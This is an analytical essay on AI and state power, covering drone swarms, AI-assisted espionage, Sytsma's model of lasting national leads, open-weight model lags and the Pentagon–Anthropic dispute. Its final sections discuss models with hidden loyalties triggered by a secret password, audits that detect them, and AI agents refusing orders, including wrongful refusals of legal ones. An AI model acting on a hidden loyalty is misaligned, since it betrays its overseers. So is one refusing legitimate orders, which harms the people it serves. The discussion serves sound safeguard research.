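Demonstrations have gone much further. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a military test and said that one soldier was supervising more than 200 drones. Another Chinese system, Atlas, can reportedly control 96 drones from one command vehicle, which may carry several people. In a 2021 exercise held by DARPA, the US military research agency, one person supervised more than 100 drones and ground robots in a mock town. Julie Adams and her colleagues estimated that the operator's mental workload passed the overload threshold only about 3 percent of the time.

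| | People | Drones | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian airfield attack | 117 | 117 | Combat |
| Swarmer, typical use | 3 | 3 | Combat |
| Swarmer, largest reported use | probably 3 | 8 | Combat |
| DARPA exercise | 1 | Over 100, with ground robots | Exercise |
| Chinese military test | 1 | Over 200 | Demonstration |

The last two rows differ from the combat figures partly because "directing" 200 drones can mean drawing a search area on a map or deciding what each drone should attack. In combat, an enemy also jams radio links, shoots down drones and puts out decoys, which demonstrations don't have to reproduce fully. Most of the combat evidence is over a year old, and armies keep their newest methods secret, so current ratios may be higher.

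Even a very high ratio of drones to operators wouldn't remove most people from the work. At 200 drones per operator, a million drones would need only 5,000 operators. But if one person on the ground could charge, arm and launch 20 drones a day, launching them all in one day would take another 50,000 people. A state would have to automate the ground work too before it could rely on a few loyal officers.

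Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but both sides build millions of them and neither has overwhelmed the other. These drones are far from giving either side a force that could defeat every army in the world.

### Has anyone combined them?

No public source shows a state using AI to direct surveillance, espionage, persuasion and drones as one operation. Several cases combine two or three of these. The Russian spies stole designs and email from companies that supply military drones, and also broke into live camera feeds. A group aligned with the Chinese government monitored more than 100 WhatsApp groups, picked out people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters, and used Claude to write messages offering them money for information. It also planned a campaign against Uyghur journalists. Anthropic thinks a contractor probably did this for Chinese state security, but has low confidence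 in that judgement.

In the Syrian case, one operator who spoke no Arabic could supervise AI that monitored people, chose whom to approach and helped persuade them. But the operation involved a small group, and a person still passed the work between stages.

The closest known link between surveillance and killing comes from Gaza. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an air strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts. If the officers' account is right, surveillance was linked to killing without a drone swarm or an autocratic government, and human review did little to slow the process.

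The clearest proof that a government had combined AI surveillance, espionage, persuasion and drones would be records tracing every step to one instruction. For example, a police model might flag a union leader, and then spying agents would copy her messages, persuasion agents would write to her colleagues, and a drone would follow her car. If an official had to approve each handoff between these systems, the logs would also record how long he took and how often he refused.

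Shared databases are an earlier sign. Two Iranian units with no staff or code in common fed their findings into the same case-management system, Arman, where each person's file has a tab for "action". If that file were also used to direct a drone unit or a network of fake accounts, much of the system needed to coordinate these operations would be in place. Outsiders could still miss it, because AI companies can see only what happens on their own services. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for days on a company's own machines. A state that ran open-weight models in its own data centre, as Mali's intelligence service does on a small scale, would leave no such records with an AI company.

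## Whether an early national lead would last

The first state with good AI for surveillance, hacking or drones keeps that advantage only until other states have it too. Past technological leads have usually faded. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. A head start of a few months hardly matters if AI spreads as easily, but it could keep growing if each advance helps the leader make the next one before others can copy the first.

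### Gaps that feed one another

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model for the American research organisation RAND to find out when a lead grows and when it fades. He calls an economic advantage decisive if it keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time.

The model divides the world into a leading bloc and a following one. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much work they give it) and hardware (the chips and data centres that run it). A lead in one area can widen the lead in the others. Better AI is worth using for more tasks, and wider use produces data that improve the AI and income that pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the gaps narrow as the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of easy new uses.

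When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations describe the technology gap x and the deployment gap z:

change in x per year = λx · x + β · z

change in z per year = ρ · x + λz · z

The gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality, and each increase of about 0.7 doubles the leader's advantage. β measures how much use improves AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. λx and λz are the rates at which the two gaps would change by themselves. A negative rate means that a gap tends to close. For example, a λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up the next improvement, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

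Without an explosion, the technology gap holds steady if learning from use exactly replaces what copying takes away, so that β · z = −λx · x. The deployment gap holds steady if ρ · x = −λz · z. Multiplying these two conditions gives βρ = λxλz, so the gaps grow without limit if

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma made up several cases to show what this means. In three of them, λx and λz have the same value:

| Case | β | ρ | λx and λz | βρ | λxλz | With plentiful hardware |
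|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.81 | 0.04 | Gaps grow |
| Stable gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Gaps grow |
| Scaling wall | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Gaps close |

In the flywheel case, the gaps double about once a year. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. A leader whose AI is twice as good would be 4 times ahead after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. It's hard to believe any industry could keep this up, and in the model a hardware shortage usually slows it down.

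When hardware is scarce, the leader has to turn its extra income into data centres before it can use more AI. Gaps then grow if βμ > λx(λh + μ), where μ is how strongly income raises investment in hardware and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes. The flywheel case still meets this condition (0.09 against 0.02), but its gaps now take about four and a half years to double. The "stable gap" case no longer meets it (0.01 against 0.015). Its gaps shrink, but they would take more than 30 years to halve, so a follower could hardly tell them from a permanent lead.

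### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly, which made eight groups of runs. In each group, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, while between 39 and 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. Two blocs that started equal would reach that gap if the leader's growth rate stayed about 26 percentage points higher for all 20 years. The remaining runs diverged too, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

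A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how many runs converged. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent involved an intelligence explosion.

These percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose for his inputs and are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is above zero. In his equations, a positive λx guarantees that the gap grows, whatever values he drew for the other numbers from the ranges he chose. Nearly two thirds of the runs therefore had to diverge.

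Anyone who disagrees with that assumption can reweight the results. The gap reached a hundredfold in 1,942 of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx (78 percent) and in 82 of the roughly 1,500 others (5.5 percent). Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI progress will feed on itself would get 0.1 × 78 + 0.9 × 5.5, or about 13 percent, instead of the 51 percent in the full set of runs.

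Even the 13 percent figure depends on the ranges assumed for the other parameters. Sytsma drew β and ρ evenly between 0 and 1 and says that past experience doesn't indicate their size. At the midpoints of his ranges for runs without an explosion, βρ is 0.25 and λxλz is about 0.03, so most of those runs would diverge too if hardware were plentiful. The hardware shortage is the main reason few of them produce extreme gaps.

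The upper limit for λx also depends on a guess about copying. Sytsma started from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, which is growth of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He supposed that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. He then assumed that half of the addition matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of that half after others copy the rest, which gives a limit of about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be 0.21.

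He also seems to misapply the result. The calculation shows how much the faster research would add to the gap each year, but the model uses it as the rate at which the gap compounds, which makes a large gap grow much faster.

### If the follower acts late

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits to act until the leader's income is five times its own. The stronger of his two policies, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of chips and infrastructure. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5 percent of the runs with an intelligence explosion and 92.8 percent of those without one. A weak version prevented it in 3 percent and 30 percent, respectively. Even at full strength, "ecosystem containment", which limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries' markets, prevented less than 1 percent of such gaps in runs with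 an explosion and 19 percent in runs without one.

The result for explosions is more pessimistic than it needs to be, because full-strength denial lowers λx by only 0.06, which can't stop progress from feeding on itself when λx is 0.3 or 0.4. The 92.8 percent figure also rests on only about 80 runs. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with an explosion, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of extreme gaps if the follower started early. But without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of starting points.

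Denial also works only if the follower controls something the leader needs. China could withhold refined rare earths from the United States, and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, but most countries control nothing comparable.

The model leaves out third countries, alliances, trade in goods, political reactions and the possibility that a bloc loses control of its AI. It assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, and it measures income, not military power. Its most important limitation for whether a lead lasts is that copying never speeds up as the gap widens, although a follower far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if copying did speed up, gaps that grow without limit in his model could settle at a large but finite size.

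Sytsma's model is still useful for showing which quantities matter. In it, a leader stays ahead only if feedback outpaces copying, and researchers can at least look for evidence of both. Davidson's growth equation, in which larger economies grow faster, has no term for copying.

### How far behind the copies are

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by an average of three months. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months. Chinese companies made most of the strongest open-weight models on Epoch AI's list, so these figures also roughly indicate how far China trails the United States.

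The four-month figure may understate how far behind the followers were. Over the same period, they trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index of AI capability. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, explains why such lags can mislead. On another index, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, and nobody knew how long an open model would take to reach that score.

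Cyber tasks matter more to a state than most of what AI tests measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was four to seven months behind closed models on these tasks, while its earlier internal tests of open-weight models had shown a gap of six to ten months. GLM-5.2 did relatively better on short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, which are closer to an intelligence service's work, it matched a closed model from seven months earlier. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

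Test scores can also exaggerate how useful a copy is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025. It considers the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money. If this is right, the followers have become more useful even though the measured lag hasn't shrunk.

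### Theft, imitation and chips

A follower can steal a leading model's trained parameters, or it can train its own model on the leading model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. But if distillation explains much of the followers' progress, the four-month lag is weak evidence of how far behind they would be if a leader kept its best models to itself, because they would have no answers from those models to train on.

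Hardware is harder to copy than models. By the estimates Sytsma used, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. In a summary of his report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he argues that DeepSeek narrowed the gap in models but not the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. A country with a model as good as the leader's but a fifth of the computing capacity could run only a fifth as many agents.

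The United States has tried to preserve that difference since October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers still took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. If each of those 140,000 chips matched an H100, together they would have more computing capacity than Huawei's data centre at Horinger, but less than 1 percent of the world's total in early 2026. Smuggling on this scale could supply a few ambitious laboratories, but not a government that wants to use AI in every ministry.

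Chinese companies can also get access to chips legally. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries too, and the remote-access rules of November 2026 only partly prevent this.

It's hard to say how much chip controls have achieved, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Jake Sullivan, who oversaw many of the controls as President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that the controls' value depends on why catching up is easy or hard. In their essay, republished by Kritik Bakış as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that the controls become nearly useless if China builds good chips of its own, but still buy time if it catches up by theft or distillation.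 The controls may also encourage Chinese companies to develop the chips that would make the controls obsolete.

### Spies at human speed

All of this evidence comes from a period when people still direct most AI research. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about what will happen to copying when AI takes over that role.

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson expects technology to spread widely unless a government works hard to stop it. AI can do cognitive work, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies could earn more by having their AI direct German workers in German factories than by keeping it at home. Those factories would then make robots, which would build the next generation of robots in Germany. Rivals can also learn from small clues. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a chart showing that longer thinking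 gave better answers made it much easier for others to build something similar. Exporters also can't stop customers from taking robots apart to learn how they work.

Kokotajlo replied that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, while progress may not. If AI made the leader advance a hundred times faster than today, a rival's engineers might still need months to understand a new product, and by then it would be long out of date. He expects human spies to become useless when AI systems do the research, because almost no one would know the secrets, and he expects the leader's AI to be very good at keeping hackers out. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* adds that spies did well in the Industrial Revolution because they had decades to steal from a whole economy. An AI company could keep its ideas in one place, and rivals would have only months or years to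 get them.

Davidson objected that AI would speed up copying too. It would, for a rival that has AI about as good as the leader's. Suppose that a product takes six months to copy at today's pace and the leader now moves a hundred times faster:

| Rival's speed, compared with today | Time to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (people only) | 6 months | 50 years |
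| 10 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | Under 2 days | 6 months |

Whether a lead lasts therefore depends on the leader's speed relative to the follower's. The two speeds stay close as long as companies sell their best models and imitators are only a few months behind. They could diverge quickly during an intelligence explosion, when a few months make an enormous difference. Using the assumptions of the *AI 2027* scenario, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead would be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He conceded that a country using six-month-old AI might then copy too slowly to catch up.

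He still thinks followers would get a second chance. Software improvements must level off at some point, after which followers would have roughly equal AI. If factories took years to multiply, followers could catch up in that time. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry by then.

By a rough calculation, a country with a quarter of the world's industry would have to double its machines in less than four months to reach half in six, even if no other country built anything. At Davidson's initial doubling time of a year, reaching half would take about 19 months. Kokotajlo's case for a lasting lead therefore depends on an industrial boom nearly as abrupt as the one in software, and there is much less reason to expect the industrial one.

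Whether a lead lasts also depends on how many companies in the leading country sell access to top models. If several American companies do, a German manufacturer can rent a model from one of them and use it to copy American products. If only one company had such models, it could refuse, and it would have good reason to if it had developed those products itself. A government that merged its leading AI projects to protect them from spies would also make it easier to keep other countries behind.

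### What to watch

The lag of open-weight models is the easiest indicator to follow, but it should be measured in capability as well as in months. If progress accelerates while the lag stays at four months, the gap in capability grows. The lag's rise from three to four months is too small to support either side.

Comparing how much AI speeds up research in different laboratories would directly test Kokotajlo's argument. If Chinese laboratories using models that are a few months old get about the same speedup as Anthropic, where METR reported a near doubling, the ratio of speeds stays near one and Davidson's view looks more plausible. If they get a much smaller speedup, the leader's better models have begun to widen its lead.

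It would also help to know how long companies use their best models internally before they sell them, and how much better those models are than the ones on sale. Public indexes miss most of this. If the delay grew from weeks to a year, imitators would be studying old technology, even if the published lag looked the same.

Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI use expands, how much of the income from it goes into hardware, and how much the models improve from being used. The last is the hardest to see from outside. One could check whether AI improves faster in jobs where it has many paying customers than in similar jobs where it has few, although a difference might only mean that companies put more effort into the tasks that sell.

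To judge whether a lead in the physical economy would last, researchers would need to measure how long rivals take to match a new chip or robot, and how long a robot factory takes to produce enough machines to equip another factory. If the time to equip another factory falls from years to a few months, but rivals still take as long to match new products, they would have little time to respond.

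## Who inside a state could refuse or stop it

A leader still needs people at home to carry out his orders, however far ahead of other countries his government is. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

A refusal often only delays an order until the leader finds someone else. In October 1973, Richard Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening. Public anger then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

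AI could take over the work of some of the people who can refuse, but not all of them:

| Who can refuse | What a ruler needs from them | Could AI provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Investigations, payments, paperwork | Much of it |
| Soldiers and police | Force | Only with robots that need few human crews |
| AI suppliers | Models, chips, updates | Not by itself, but a rival supplier could |
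| Courts | Rulings that others accept as lawful | No |
| Legislatures | Laws and money | No, though AI revenue could reduce the need for taxes |
| Voters | Office | No, though AI could influence them |

Judges, legislators and voters have authority that a ruler cannot get from AI, but they have few people of their own to enforce their decisions. A judge who rules against a president relies on officials to obey the ruling, and ultimately on police and soldiers not to side with the president. If AI agents that obeyed only the president replaced those officials, police and soldiers, the president could ignore the judge more easily.

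### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The clearest recent test of a supplier's refusal involved Anthropic, whose Claude model American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

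That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

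On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

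Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, issued orders to stop using Claude, most of them within hours.

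### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same night. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. These terms sound close to Anthropic's, but the Pentagon can change the weapons limit by changing its own policy. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

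Google and xAI also agreed to classified work, and Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in their contracts too. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the list of parties in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In 2018, staff protests led Google not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies.

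### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She barred agencies from enforcing Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott.

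Lin relied mainly on the government's own record. The government had justified the designation entirely with a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model it has already delivered. The government eventually dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

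The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a different statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, while the one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas therefore held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. It was enough that the company could train its restrictions into Claude, so that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

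The court had two main pieces of evidence that this could happen. Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin's account makes both look weaker. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an executive had questioned Claude's use, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

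Katsas also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for covert sabotage. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern that openly agreed licence terms could now count as a security threat. Michael welcomed the ruling because it meant that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

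The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's order still protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). It was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

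### What the refusal achieved

One can read the dispute as proof that a supplier can refuse. Anthropic kept its two limits, the government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and a court blocked the broadest penalties. Officials still wanted the company's newest model, Claude Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it by April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

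But the Pentagon found another supplier within hours, and GenAI.mil gained hundreds of thousands of users without Claude. Similarly, after the September 2001 attacks, the phone company Qwest refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order, but AT&T cooperated. Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of some uses, but there's no sign that it stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted.

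Spreading strong AI among many companies guards against a coup by one of them, but it also makes it harder for any one company to block a government order by refusing it. If each of four equally good suppliers had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing an order, all four would refuse only about 6 percent of the time. A single supplier with the same chance of refusing would block the order half the time, but a leader who took over that company would control the best AI in the country.

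### Should a company decide?

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. This is a serious argument even for people who share Anthropic's concerns, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company could also refuse something the public wants. Commanders also need to know before a battle whether their equipment will work. In 2022, Elon Musk declined to extend Starlink's satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, so one businessman's decision limited how a country could defend its own territory.

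However, this is a better argument for legislation than for a defence secretary's demand. Where Congress hasn't acted, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the executive, even though the phrase sounds like deference to the law. A congressional ban on certain kinds of surveillance or weapons would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by changing contractors. Until Congress acts, a company can reasonably decline to sell for such uses. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes. It is harder to say whether the Pentagon may also punish a company for refusing.

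### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that would still work if machines replaced officials and soldiers. They want AI systems to follow the law rather than one leader, auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, and several branches of government to have access to strong AI.

The three concede that authorities can disagree about what the law requires. When Trump told agencies to drop Claude, a law-following agent at the Treasury would have had to decide whether his order was legal. Six months later, Lin said the agencies had broken the law by carrying it out. A month after that, the appeals court upheld a closely related Pentagon decision. An agent that treats the president's lawyers as the final authority offers little protection. But if the agent relied on its own reading of the constitution, its developer would take on a role much like a supreme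 court's in deciding what the constitution means.

As a compromise, agents could refuse only blatant crimes, such as firing on peaceful protesters, and refer doubtful orders to a judge or inspector. But even rare mistakes would cause friction, and officials would soon want a way to override refusals. Suppose that agents receive 100,000 orders a day, ten of them illegal, and that they refuse all ten but also wrongly refuse one legal order in a thousand. They would refuse about 110 orders a day, roughly 100 of them legal.

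Under the appeals court's decision, if a company trains a model, without the Pentagon's agreement, to refuse certain military orders, the Pentagon can cite that training as grounds to exclude it. Such refusals would therefore need the government's consent or an act of Congress.

Whether an audit finds a hidden loyalty depends on what the auditors can inspect. If a model acts on its hidden loyalty only when it reads a secret password of ten random letters, a million random guesses would have about a one in 140 million chance of finding it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only chat with it failed. Governments could require such access, but intelligence agencies may resist it for their own models.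 Michael's memo also suggests that a government might misuse an audit by having an official with a stake in the result produce the finding it wants.

Giving Congress and the courts their own strong AI would help them keep up with an executive that has millions of AI agents. Congress could have its agents read every contract and search agency records for signs of abuse. But if the president's party controls Congress, its leaders may not want to look. More copies of a powerful model also give spies more chances to steal it.

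Congress's access to AI also depends on who supplies it. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government. On the day of Trump's order, the agency announced that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. If Congress got its AI through an executive agency, a president could try to cut off access during an investigation. To avoid that risk, Congress would need its own contract and computers.

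### What American and European law limits

American surveillance law restricts how the government collects information more than how it uses information it already has. The Fourth Amendment limits searches, and since 1978 the government has generally needed a court order to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that police usually need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been. But agencies have bought similar location data from brokers without a warrant. AI agents could combine purchased data, public posts and government files into a profile of every American, perhaps without breaking any of these rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data, but the Senate never voted on it.

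Congress can also cut off a programme's funding. In 2003, it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. Parts of the programme reportedly continued at the National Security Agency, so the vote by Congress wasn't a complete check.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, revised in 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. The directive does not ban these weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case, and the secretary can replace the directive. An 1878 law limits when the army can enforce domestic law, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops in some emergencies.

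The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does even less to limit the government. It covers how companies develop AI and doesn't restrict what a president may order an agency to do with it. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

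On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. The Force can use only powers the president already has and can delegate, unless Congress gives it others. It might coordinate agencies or influence who gets federal contracts, but it would need legislation to gain a general power to license models or fine their developers. Because it answers to the president, it could hardly restrain him, though it could restrain a company or an agency on his behalf.

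The EU's AI Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and limits police use of live facial recognition in public places. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. National constitutions and human rights courts still limit the exempt uses, though judges may struggle to review a secret system.

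### Refusal in China

China also has written limits on government power. Its 2021 privacy law applies to government bodies, and citizens can sue agencies. But Communist Party committees oversee the courts, and the armed forces answer to the party rather than to the legislature. When the National People's Congress voted in 2018 to abolish the limit on presidential terms, only two of nearly 3,000 delegates voted against it.

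A Chinese supplier, which must by law assist the intelligence services, would find it very hard to do what Anthropic did. After Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities took less than two weeks to halt the share sale of Ant Group, the financial company he had founded. Rules from 2023 also require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese developers have to train their models to refuse some requests, but these refusals are meant to restrict users rather than officials.

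Even so, people in China have sometimes refused orders. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and other officers took his troops into the city. In November 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across several cities, and the government dropped most restrictions within weeks. The protests were probably only part of the reason, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering.

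Rulers in China have less to fear from courts, legislatures and companies than from soldiers who hesitate, local officials who stall, and crowds too large to arrest. AI soldiers and officials could remove much of that resistance. An American president who replaced his officials with AI would still face judges and elections, at least for a while, so automation might free China's leaders from domestic resistance sooner.

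### Testing a check under pressure

A refusal is strong evidence of a working check only if the government badly wanted something and failed to get it elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence because OpenAI was ready to sell. Lin's orders are somewhat better evidence. The government told her that it hadn't yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and she attributed this to her preliminary injunction. Officials apparently obeyed a judge for five months in a dispute the president had made personal, although they gave up little by obeying.

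Governments could test other safeguards before an emergency. Inspectors could send agents realistic illegal orders in a superior's name, mixed with unusual but legal ones, and publish how often the agents refused each kind. They could secretly give a test model a hidden loyalty and see whether the regular auditors found it. A legislature could check whether its AI kept working when an executive agency tried to cut off access.

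Such drills can't show what people would do when their careers or freedom were at stake. If the full appeals court ruled for Anthropic, the Pentagon could comply and still buy everything it needed from OpenAI. Compliance would be much better evidence of a court's power if the court blocked the only supplier able to do something the president urgently wanted.
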